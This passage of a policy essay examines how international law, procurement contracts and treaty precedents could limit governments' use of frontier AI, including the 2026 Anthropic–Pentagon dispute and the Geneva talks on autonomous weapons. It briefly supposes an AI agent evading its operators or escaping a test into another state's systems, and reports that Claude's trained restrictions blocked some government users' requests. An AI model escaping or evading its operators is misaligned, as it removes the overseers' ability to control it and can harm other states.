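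Even if conduct is attributable to a state, the state is responsible only if the conduct breaches an international obligation. Sending troops into another country without consent would normally be a breach, but an honest mistake might excuse the state. After a US warship mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacker and shot it down in 1988, the United States suggested that such an error might not make a state responsible, and several other governments seemed to agree. For cyber operations, the International Law Blog's *Artificial Intelligence, Causation and State Responsibility in Cyberspace* (2026) separates factual causation, meaning that the harm would not have happened without the conduct, from legal causation, which also requires a sufficiently direct and foreseeable link. After the OpenAI incidents of 2026, a ministry would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen an AI agent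 going astray.

The ministry might also plead force majeure, an unforeseen event beyond its control that made compliance impossible. Article 23 rules this out if the state's own conduct contributed to the situation or if it had assumed the risk, and choosing to deploy an agent probably does both. Even if the plea succeeds, the state may still owe compensation.

The neighbouring state therefore has a good legal claim but may struggle to pursue it. The International Court of Justice can hear the case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, and the evidence is on the ministry's servers. The claim also comes too late to help in the most dangerous hour, when the neighbour must decide whether it is under attack.

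### What the older law leaves open

These rules cover the results of a state's conduct well. They prohibit a state from killing civilians unlawfully, persecuting protesters or violating another state's borders, and it cannot excuse a breach by blaming the software. They require much less of a state before harm occurs.

Testing before deployment is the partial exception. Boutin argues that states must test the AI systems they develop or buy, not only because of Article 36 but also because they must ensure respect for the law of war and protect human rights. She adds that "wilful blindness" is no excuse. On this reading, a state could be in breach before anyone was harmed. The reading is plausible, but it does not specify what tests a welfare office or an intelligence unit must run, set a standard for passing them, or identify anyone outside the government who should receive the results.

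None of these three bodies of law specifies how a state must protect a model's weights from theft. The nearest rules concern deliberate transfers. A state may not knowingly help another to break international law, and Boutin thinks the Arms Trade Treaty arguably covers AI for use in weapons, as a part or component. A ministry that left its planning model's weights on a poorly guarded server would not have transferred them, even if a rival copied them.

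Losing control of an AI agent does not by itself breach general international law. If an agent evaded its operators for a day without harming anyone or intruding on another state, a court would have no wrongful act to examine. The law does not expressly require an off switch, logs that the agent cannot alter, or a rehearsed way of working without the model. The ICRC usually stresses how much existing law covers, but it wants new binding rules for autonomous weapons, including a requirement that a human be able to deactivate them where feasible. It also urges states to consider whether existing law limits autonomous cyber tools enough.

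A duty to notify other states has some basis in a 1949 case in which the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for damage to British warships that struck mines in its waters. The court found that Albania must have known about the mines and had not warned the ships. By analogy, a government that knows its AI agent has entered an ally's health system should tell that ally. But because the duty depends on knowledge, it gives a security service little reason to search its logs, and it sets no deadline in hours.

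Premise 2 therefore holds in a narrower form. Existing law already forbids the worst things a state could do with frontier AI, and it binds armies and intelligence agencies that the AI treaties leave out. It mainly lacks preventive duties and anyone able to enforce the prohibitions. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) asks states to create accessible ways for people harmed by military AI to obtain a remedy, which many victims of air strikes abroad lack.

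A new treaty could also undermine these duties. In international law a specific rule can displace a general one, so a state might cite a weak AI treaty, or its exemptions, as evidence that governments had agreed to relax the older duties for AI. The ICRC's proposals for autonomous weapons avoid this by making the new limits additional to existing law. Any treaty on governments' use of AI would need a similar clause.

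## Procurement rules and limits set by contract

Most armies buy their AI models. Procurement, the rules and contracts by which a government buys goods and services, therefore covers security services that the Council of Europe convention and the EU AI Act mostly do not. If procurement rules already kept those services to safe uses of frontier AI, premise 2 would fail and a new treaty would add little. The best test so far comes from the United States, where the Pentagon and one of its suppliers spent most of 2026 disputing two limits in a contract.

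### Where safeguards can enter a purchase

*Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), divides a typical military purchase into six phases. The military identifies its needs, turns them into technical requirements, invites bids, evaluates them and negotiates, manages the contract and delivery, and reviews the result. A buyer can add a safeguard in each phase, and the defence ministry's AI agent is an example of how this might work.

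| Step | Possible safeguard | For the defence ministry's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Ask whether the job needs AI, and write limits that testers can check | The agent must halt as soon as an officer tells it to |
| Tender | Publish what bidders have to prove | Bidders report error rates on simulated orders |
| Testing | The ministry's own staff check the supplier's results | Testers try to provoke an order across the border |
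| Contract terms | Fix the permitted uses and who answers for failures | No orders to units near the border without an officer's approval |
| Monitoring | Repeat the tests after every change of model | Auditors read logs that the agent cannot alter |
| Exit | Keep a second supplier or a way of working without the model | Staff rehearse planning by hand |

Goussac and Boulanin think the requirement and contract steps of procurement offer the most opportunity to set limits. A limit that the military writes down before inviting bids costs little because suppliers can design for it, while adding one to a finished system is expensive. The contract then sets out what the supplier must deliver and prove. A ministry that doesn't consider the border until the agent is running can no longer use either step to set limits.

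The six phases suit aircraft better than software. The US Air Force conceived the F-35 fighter in the mid-1990s and received the first ones in 2011, while an AI model may be out of date within a year. Armies are therefore buying AI faster and in repeated rounds, so that testing and negotiation happen at the same time. Britain's Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 set a target of three months for contracts to exploit commercial technology, compared with two years for major platforms. Three months is enough to test a chatbot that summarises reports but very little for an agent that sends orders, and a ministry in a hurry would be tempted to rely on the supplier's own test results.

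Faster procurement need not weaken safeguards, since a buyer who returns to the supplier every few months can try to change the terms each time. But Goussac and Boulanin, who interviewed officials and ran a closed workshop, found it difficult to establish whether states are using those opportunities to carry out their promises on responsible military AI.

The evidence from the United States is discouraging. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub 2026), a Brennan Center report, says that the Pentagon has sharply cut its department-wide work on testing major weapons and assessing the risk to civilians. Toh and Ayoub also doubt that the Pentagon always has the data to check suppliers' claims, because many of the systems are proprietary. Better testing might have revealed that the drones American start-ups sent to Ukraine were error-prone and easy to jam.

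### American rules for buyers

American civilian agencies buy AI under M-25-22, a memorandum that the White House budget office issued in April 2025. Their contracts must stop suppliers from training commercial models on non-public government data without the agency's consent, protect the agency from dependence on one supplier, and let it monitor performance. These terms mainly protect the government as a customer. The rules on high-impact uses, which protect people such as welfare claimants, are in a companion memorandum, M-25-21. Neither memorandum applies to national security systems.

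In the defence authorisation act for 2026, Congress required the Pentagon to set up a team to develop a common way of assessing AI models. Under Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, parts of the government now have early access to frontier models, which should help their testers. Both measures may improve what officials know about a model before they rely on it, but officials can know a model very well and still put it to a bad use.

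On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered Pentagon officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. This language lets the government use a model for any purpose the law permits, even if the supplier's own policy forbids it. The contract is then only as strict as existing law, which places few preventive duties on security services. The Pentagon's own lawyers also make the first judgement on what is lawful, usually in secret.

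### The two uses that Anthropic refused

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. Judge Rita Lin set out what happened next, most of it undisputed, in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic allowed the Pentagon more than it allows ordinary customers, including offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but its terms always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. For two years the Pentagon did not treat these restrictions as a danger. It gave Anthropic a top secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

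In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing Claude's place on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief. He did not think Claude could yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how grave a mistake could be. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that existing law "was not written to address", and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended.

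The two reasons are different in kind. A supplier that warns a customer about what its product can't safely do is behaving like any careful manufacturer. The surveillance argument is a criticism of the law, close to premise 2, and many people who agree with it would still prefer a legislature to act on it.

The raid on Caracas on 3 January made matters worse. An Anthropic executive questioned a software contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, which press reports identified as the raid. Michael wrote that this raised the question of whether Anthropic would disable its software. The record doesn't show whether the executive was worried about Claude's abilities, the legality of the operation or something else. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to the use.

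On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, the Pentagon would label it a supply chain risk, a category Congress created to keep sabotaged technology out of government systems. Alternatively, the Pentagon might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs, to force Anthropic to provide Claude without the limits. Lin later remarked that the second threat would have made Anthropic essential to national security rather than a danger to it.

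Anthropic refused in public on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and some others. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defence. On 3 March he signed formal determinations under two laws. The justification was a four-page memorandum that Michael had written the day before. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote that the two sides were "very close here".

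### Two laws and two courts

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. It challenged the designation made under a 2018 supply chain security law in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, because that law requires challenges to go directly there. It challenged the other designation, made under a 2010 law, before Lin in San Francisco. On 26 March she issued an injunction that suspended the president's order, Hegseth's ban and the 2010-law designation, but left the Pentagon free to change supplier by lawful means.

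On 8 April the Washington judges refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law while they considered it. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case history, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judges managing the Pentagon's supply of AI during a war. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that the combined effect was to bar Anthropic from new defence contracts but let it go on working for other agencies.

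In her final judgment on 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She held that the government had punished the company for protected speech, denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand, and misused the 2010 law, which concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. She read the law as covering covert acts, so that a supplier that openly insists on a contract term is not an adversary.

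The government's account of the danger had also changed. In March Michael declared that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off during an operation. Undisputed evidence then showed that Anthropic cannot reach a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems. By the summer the government worried instead that Anthropic might hide something in a future version. This did not persuade Lin, partly because the Pentagon and its contractors test every new version before using it. The procedure was also poor. Pentagon regulations require the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract, assessed it himself. There was no evidence in the record that anyone had considered a milder step.

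The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The 2018 law is broader than the 2010 one, covering the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" it so as to deny its use. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had ample support for finding such a risk, because Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. In one such episode, which Lin had examined, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked to fix the problem once it knew of it.

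Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes more of the opinion. Katsas accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble but held that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". In response to the point about remote access, he noted that the Pentagon has to keep up with new versions, each of which Anthropic shapes in training. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" appears in a list of hostile acts and means something deliberately subversive. She did not think it covered a contractor who enforces its restrictions honestly and openly.

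The courts disagreed partly because the two laws are worded differently, and the Washington majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the older one. But the courts also saw the same events differently. Lin found that Anthropic's public criticism had provoked the blacklisting, and pointed to posts that called its staff "leftwing nut jobs" and accused it of arrogance. The Washington majority found that Anthropic was blacklisted because it refused a contract term. Lin also saw no emergency that justified acting before hearing the company, while the Washington majority thought later notice was enough.

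On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

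### The policy arguments

The Pentagon's best policy argument is that a commander has to know before combat whether a tool will work, and a supplier that keeps control over some uses creates doubt about all the uses close to the restricted ones. Thayer (2026) makes this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He is a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, and filed a brief on the Pentagon's side. He accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but not that a supplier of critical AI may reserve control over lawful military uses. The argument has some force for phrases as vague as "mass surveillance". An analyst who searches ten thousand phone records can't tell from the contract whether the search counts as mass surveillance.

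A vague clause is a reason to write a clearer one, though, or to buy from another supplier. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers. Hegseth's ban on all dealings between Anthropic and military contractors went much further than replacing a product. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the company. Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cut its defence-related revenue by at least half and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

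Other suppliers have probably noticed this. Henderson wrote that Anthropic's replacement would also have to agree to the defence secretary's demands or risk becoming a national security threat in law. CCIA, a technology trade association, similarly warns of more uncertainty for contractors in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

The ruling may also discourage the kind of limit that works best. Anthropic restricts Claude through training, monitoring software and contracts. Contracts are the weakest of these on the Pentagon's systems, because Anthropic cannot see what users ask or stop them. Refusals trained into the model work even on a network the developer can't reach, but the majority treated that training as the source of the supply chain risk. If that reading stands, a supplier takes less risk by writing a limit into a contract it cannot enforce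 than by training the model to follow it.

### What the other suppliers accepted

Hours after the Pentagon cut its ties with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own deal to provide the Pentagon with AI. In an internal memo that The Information published, Amodei called the deal's "safety layer" "safety theater". He was writing as a competitor, on the night he lost the customer. But the memo does suggest that OpenAI relied on technical safeguards as well as contract language, and such safeguards could in principle be stronger than a promise.

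OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Elon Musk's company xAI signed agreements with the Pentagon in July 2025 to prototype AI agents. Toh and Ayoub report that the Pentagon has since cleared xAI's Grok for classified systems. They also describe a successful entry in a $100 million drone contest that would use an OpenAI model to turn spoken commands into instructions for machines. Whatever the individual contracts allow, Hegseth's January order pushes all of them towards permitting any lawful use. His remark that other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's concerns is probably a fair description of the firms' negotiating positions, though a group of OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief in support of Anthropic.

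According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon told its units in early March to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Anthropic's refusal to allow two uses of its models therefore led to a change of supplier and gave the public an unusually clear view of the argument, but it did not prevent either use. The Pentagon has not ruled out any future options, and there is no public evidence that it has used any model for either purpose.

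### How far a contract can limit a state

Even before the dispute, Anthropic had to trust the Pentagon to keep to the limits in their contract. The company could not see the prompts, so it could have learned of a breach only from a contractor or the press. This problem is worst with the users that treaties leave out. If the domestic intelligence unit promised its supplier not to profile political opponents and then did so, the supplier would be unlikely to find out.

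The supplier can also waive a limit. Michael said in a court declaration that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had suggested that the Pentagon could call them during an operation to ask for an exception. He cited this as proof that Anthropic wanted a veto, and having to ask a company for permission during an operation would indeed be impractical. The arrangement could also have let a general and an executive set aside a protection for the public by phone, without anyone else knowing. The public usually can't read the contracts either. Toh and Ayoub note that the Pentagon keeps its AI inventories secret and that units with intelligence missions may classify their spending.

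Besides changing supplier, a government can avoid a supplier's objections by training its own model or downloading one whose developer has published the weights. Small states have fewer suppliers to choose from, so a developer's terms may restrict them more than they restrict the United States. But those terms reflect the preferences of a foreign company, and perhaps of its government.

The commercial version of Claude, which the bank would use, has safeguards that look for harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene. The safeguard in the government version records risk scores that Anthropic can't read, and it can't block anything. The bank also can't blacklist its supplier. A private customer is therefore under closer supervision than an intelligence agency using the same model, although this compares only one company's products.

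Contracts are still useful where buyer and supplier want the same thing. A welfare office has no reason to resist a clause on error rates or on replacing a faulty model, and its lawyers can enforce such a clause in an ordinary court. Pentagon testing of each new Claude version was also a check, and Lin relied on it when she dismissed the fear of hidden changes. Purchasing rules can make a system more reliable, but they work badly when the buyer itself is the danger, which is the case premise 1 mainly covers. Procurement rules therefore do not refute premise 2 for the security services, at least in the United States.

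### Minimum purchasing terms in a treaty

A treaty could turn some of these contract terms into duties that a state can't escape by changing supplier. As a milder first step, Goussac and Boulanin recommend that states write their obligations on military AI into purchasing procedures, publish what they expect of suppliers, including acceptable error rates and testing protocols, and discuss procurement in international talks. Each state now works out its own answers, and a shared vocabulary would help even without a treaty. Goussac and Boulanin expect difficulties with technical skill, commercial secrets and the opacity of some systems. Their proposals leave out office uses such as logistics and personnel, so they would cover the defence ministry's agent but not its human resources chatbot.

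Toh and Ayoub focus on domestic checks, arguing for rules and oversight from acquisition through training to deployment, and for evidence that a system is safe and respects fundamental rights before the military relies on it. They also warn that technology executives are gaining influence over how the Pentagon buys and tests their companies' products. A treaty would have to guard against that influence too, because requiring tests achieves little if suppliers design them.

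Four terms seem worth requiring. The buyer would test each model itself, in the setting where it will be used, and again whenever a new version replaces it. The contract would list forbidden uses, and a court or a parliamentary committee with security clearance could read the list. The supplier could report a suspected breach to that court or committee without losing its clearance. A government could end the contract over a supplier's refusal, but could not punish the company's unrelated business.

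The last term responds to the events of February 2026. It is modest because a state could still buy from anyone and, as Lin found, American law already forbids much of what the government did. The US government would probably still resist it, having argued in court that it needed discretion. The reporting term would help only if the supplier knew of something to report, so on a classified network it would mostly protect contractors' staff who work inside that network.

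States have accepted common purchasing rules before, though to promote trade. Parties to the World Trade Organization's Government Procurement Agreement promise to open many public contracts to each other's companies and to publish how they award them. But the agreement lets a party take any action "it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests when buying arms or anything indispensable for national defence. This clause is self-judging, meaning that each party decides for itself what is necessary, and negotiators would ask for the same wording in an agreement on AI.

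Minimum contract terms would also not cover models that a state builds for itself, because there is no purchase. A government could therefore avoid the terms by moving the work in-house, which the richest military powers could do most easily. To close this gap, a treaty would have to place the duties to test models, keep logs and stay within a list of permitted uses on the state as the user, with contracts as one way of carrying them out.

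## What states have accepted in other treaties and in talks on military AI

Part of premise 3 is that governments would sign a treaty limiting their own use of frontier AI, and older treaties are the best evidence on whether they would. Governments have often accepted international rules on dangerous technology, but they have usually exempted their armed forces or written a milder rule for them. Bans that cover armed forces are rarer. On military AI, governments have so far issued many declarations but agreed to no binding limit.

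### Leaving the military out

The easiest way to keep armed forces out of a treaty is to define its subject to exclude anything military. The *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994), which the International Atomic Energy Agency drew up after the Chernobyl disaster, applies to any "land-based civil nuclear power plant". The word "land-based" excludes submarines and "civil" excludes reactors that make material for bombs, so the convention needs no separate clause on defence.

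The Convention on Nuclear Safety applies the same rules to state-owned and private power companies running civil plants. Nobody may run a plant without a licence. Operators must assess safety before construction and throughout a plant's life, and neighbouring states must receive information for their own emergency planning. Article 8 also requires each government to keep its regulator separate from any body that promotes or uses nuclear energy. Governments accepted this limit on how they organise their own ministries. Critics want something close to it for AI, where the same government often regulates, buys and promotes models.

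Governments could accept this because the convention contains few obligations that they could clearly breach. It sets principles and leaves the detailed standards to each state. Parties report to one another and discuss the reports in private, and Article 27 protects information about national security. If two parties disagree about what the text means, they consult. The convention entered into force in October 1996, a little over two years after its adoption.

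The Joint Convention of 1997, on spent nuclear fuel and radioactive waste, also excludes military material, but a state can bring its military waste under the convention by declaring it covered or by transferring it permanently to an exclusively civilian programme. The preamble, in the copy published by Britain's foreign ministry, FCDO (2012), recognises that excluded military waste should still be managed in line with the convention's objectives. This sets an expectation but imposes no duty, rather like the "understanding" in the national security clause of the Council of Europe's AI convention.

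The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The Joint Convention on the Safety of Spent Fuel Management* (2003) shows why this treaty was easy to ratify. The committee told senators that the treaty would not affect American military operations "in any way" and that each party had absolute discretion over what it reported about military material. The US government promised to report only what was already public. Its reports would cost about $200,000 a year to prepare, the nuclear industry supported the treaty, and Congress would not have to pass any new law. The committee approved the treaty by 19 votes to 0.

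A treaty this mild can still be useful. According to the same Senate report, American officials used reviews under the nuclear safety convention to set goals for aid to Russia and Ukraine, and to identify the regulators of China, Armenia and Pakistan as needing attention. The transfer rule also has more effect than it seems to, because the United States normally hands its military waste to civilian programmes for disposal. An AI treaty could copy this rule, so that a model built for an army would come under the civil rules once a tax office started using it.

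### Milder rules for warships, reactors and submarine fuel

Article 236 of the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea exempts warships, and other state ships on non-commercial service, from the convention's rules on protecting the marine environment. But each state must still ensure, through measures "not impairing operations or operational capabilities", that these ships act consistently with the convention "so far as is reasonable and practicable". The 1973 convention on pollution from ships contains nearly the same wording.

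Navies could accept Article 236 because each state decides for itself what is practicable, and no other state may board a warship to check. But such a duty gives a navy's lawyers something to cite when an admiral wants to dump waste at sea. It also requires the government to have measures in place beforehand, which general international law seldom requires. A defence ministry would struggle to argue that logging its AI agent's actions impairs operations.

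States accepted a firmer duty after Chernobyl, when the Soviet Union was slow to tell its neighbours about the accident. Within five months governments had adopted a convention on early notification. If an accident may affect other countries, the state responsible must notify them. The convention covers "any nuclear reactor wherever located", including reactors on warships, but states may choose whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons. The duty applies only after an accident has happened, and a state that kept quiet would probably be found out anyway, because other countries can detect the radiation. An escaped AI agent might leave no comparable trace leading back to the ministry that ran it.

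A special procedure covers nuclear submarine fuel. States without nuclear weapons that belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty must let the IAEA keep track of their nuclear material, but the treaty forbids them only to make explosives, and some of them wanted nuclear-powered ships. Paragraph 14 of the standard safeguards agreement lets such a state take material out of the agency's checks for a permitted military use, if it follows these steps:

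1. The state informs the agency, and confirms that the material is not subject to a promise of purely peaceful use and will not go into weapons.
2. The two agree on the period or circumstances in which checks will stop.
3. The state keeps the agency informed of the total quantity and composition of the material.
4. Checks resume once the material returns to peaceful use.

The agency's consent covers only timing and reporting, and does not involve "any approval or classified knowledge of the military activity". Paragraph 14 is still much stricter than a self-judging clause, because the state must say that it is using the exemption, which the Council of Europe's AI convention does not require.

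No state used the procedure in its first fifty years. Brazil and Australia, which both plan nuclear-powered submarines, have since opened talks with the agency about it. The procedure binds only states without nuclear weapons, and the nuclear powers decide which of their civil plants to offer for inspection. If a treaty on frontier AI followed the same pattern, the United States and China would have the fewest obligations. The procedure also fits AI badly because models can be copied. A kilogram of uranium in a submarine is not also in a power station, so the agency can keep accounts of it, but a ministry can use copies of the same model for military and civil work at once.

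### Bans that include the army

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, has no military exclusion. Each party agrees "never under any circumstances" to develop, produce, stockpile or use chemical weapons. Article VII then requires each party to prohibit everyone in its territory from doing the same things, under criminal law.

The Chemical Weapons Convention defines a chemical weapon partly by purpose. A toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose, "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". A waterworks may therefore hold chlorine, but an army may not put it in a shell. This approach suits general-purpose technology, and an AI treaty could similarly forbid particular uses of a model without restricting the model itself. But inspectors can compare the quantity of a chemical with its stated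 purpose, and a model has no quantity. The nearest equivalent is the set of systems the model can access. Access to a drone network would be inconsistent with a model's stated purpose as an office assistant, just as fifty years' supply of chlorine would be inconsistent with the purpose of a waterworks.

The Chemical Weapons Convention permits the use of toxic chemicals for law enforcement, "including domestic riot control", so police may use tear gas on demonstrators even though armies may not use it as a method of warfare. In October 2002 Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic gas into a Moscow theatre where militants held hundreds of hostages. More than 120 hostages died, most of them from the gas. The convention did not clearly forbid this. In December 2021 its parties decided, by a divided vote, that spraying such drugs for law enforcement is inconsistent with the convention. An AI treaty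 with an exception for policing would have the same weakness where state misuse matters most, because a leader who uses AI against his own citizens will call it law enforcement.

Several conditions made the ban on chemical weapons possible. Gas had worked poorly against troops with masks, and the superpowers could deter each other with nuclear weapons. The Cold War was ending, and the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed in 1990 to destroy most of their chemical stocks. Chemical companies helped design the inspections, and the convention restricts trade in certain chemicals with states that have not joined. Few of these conditions hold for frontier AI, which armed forces are buying quickly.

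Landmines are a closer comparison because armies still value them. The 1997 Ottawa Convention bans anti-personnel mines, and more than 160 states joined it, though not the United States, Russia or China. In 2025, after years of compliance, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, gave notice that they were leaving because they felt threatened. A rival's AI would probably make governments feel at least as threatened.

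None of these bans binds states more tightly than private people. The best precedent for a treaty that does is the 1984 Convention against Torture, which defines torture as something that a public official inflicts, instigates or tolerates. The same act by a private person, without official involvement, is an ordinary crime. The convention allows "no exceptional circumstances whatsoever" as an excuse, including war. More than 170 states have joined. They accepted a special rule for officials because the wrong lies in the abuse of public power, and because hardly any government would openly defend torture. Many of these states have tortured people anyway, so the number of parties is weak evidence about compliance. But it is good evidence that governments will sign a rule aimed only at themselves if the conduct is shameful enough.

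A treaty on AI could copy any of these models, with very different results for the defence ministry's agent that sends orders to units.

| Precedent | Equivalent rule for the defence ministry's agent |
|---|---|
| Convention on Nuclear Safety | None |
| Joint Convention | None, unless the ministry declares the agent or passes it to a civil office |
| Law of the sea, Article 236 | Follow the civil rules as far as the ministry finds practicable |
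| Early notification convention | Tell other states if the agent gets out of control and may affect them |
| Safeguards agreement, paragraph 14 | Report that the agent is outside the civil rules, for how long, and that it will serve no forbidden purpose |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Never let the agent do certain things, such as order an attack by itself |
| Convention against Torture | No official may use the agent to persecute people, whatever the emergency |

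### Autonomous weapons in Geneva

The longest-running talks on limiting states' own military AI take place under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties and a separate protocol for each kind of weapon. The talks concern autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. Many such weapons use narrow software rather than frontier models. But since the defence ministry's agent could one day select targets, the talks are the best available evidence of what armies will accept.

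Support for binding rules has grown. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted the resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions, though such resolutions are not binding. Government experts had been revising a separate draft text since 2024. According to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), 42 states called that draft a sufficient basis for negotiations in September 2025, and more than 70 did a year later. The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript, but Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, calls the report heavily watered down.

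The Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with this work. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the call for a binding protocol. According to Jurist, campaigners counted 98 states as either supporting a protocol or open to negotiating one. A clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a protocol by 2028. But the conference decides by consensus, which its members take to mean that any state can block a decision, and Russia blocked the agenda on the first day.

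Løvold describes how the text shrank over the last two nights. By Thursday evening every operative part was in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. On Friday a "framework protocol" appeared, but nobody seemed sure what the term meant. It became a protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions "with the presumption of a protocol", and then the same instrument without the presumption. Under the draft at about 2:00 on Saturday, states would "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to the words "negotiate", "prohibitions" and "restrictions". By 3:30 "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

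Experts will work on an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide afterwards whether to make it binding. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that existing law already governs autonomous weapons, which is partly true, but existing law is weakest on the preventive duties that a protocol could add. Accounts differ slightly on which states opposed a negotiating mandate. Løvold describes Russia as the state that would not accept the word "negotiate" at the end, while *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reproduces a press report that lists the United States among the opponents.

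The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the result "a significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. The wording gives the Swiss view some support, because the experts' previous mandate, from 2023, was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", and they may now write the instrument itself. But either Russia or the United States can still block the instrument in 2028. Supporters of a treaty could negotiate elsewhere without those two countries, as they did with landmines, but the treaty would then leave out the armies that matter most.

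### Promises about human control

Outside the treaty talks, governments agree much more readily that people should stay in charge, but some resist when others ask them to confirm it. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France declared that they would keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and in November 2024 President Biden and President Xi affirmed the same principle. A year later a UN committee voted on a resolution about AI in nuclear command systems that demanded states maintain human control and oversight. The UN press office records 118 votes in favour, 9 against and 44 abstentions. The United States, Britain, France and Russia voted against it.

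Their possible reasons include objections to other parts of the text and a dislike of the General Assembly setting rules for nuclear forces. The American delegation was more explicit about its reasons for opposing a broader resolution on military AI, which only arranged three days of discussion and a summary. Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the United States, which had supported a similar resolution in 2024, voted no in 2025, objecting that the text risked starting down an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance.

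The same shift appeared in February 2026, when governments held their third summit on responsible military AI in A Coruña, Spain. Around 60 countries, including the United States, had endorsed modest texts at each of the two earlier summits, in The Hague and Seoul. In A Coruña, 35 of the 85 governments present endorsed a list of principles, and the United States and China did not. The principles affirmed human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, encouraged clear chains of command, and asked governments to share information on how they oversee military AI where national security allowed. They were not binding, so endorsing them had mainly political consequences. The refusals are therefore stronger evidence of reluctance to accept limits than a refusal to ratify a treaty would be.

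China and the United States have done more bilaterally than in larger meetings. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, they announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents and a dialogue on AI for November. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) adds that they agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, and that the Chinese statement gave few details. A channel like this resembles the early notification convention, but it creates no duty to notify and doesn't limit anyone's use of AI. It could still matter a great deal if one side's cyber agent escaped from a test into the other side's ministry, because the two governments could talk before either assumed an attack.

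Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced their understanding on television on 20 November. He said AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" and that competition between the two countries would not affect this. A few hours later, American diplomats in Geneva helped keep a very similar promise out of a treaty mandate.

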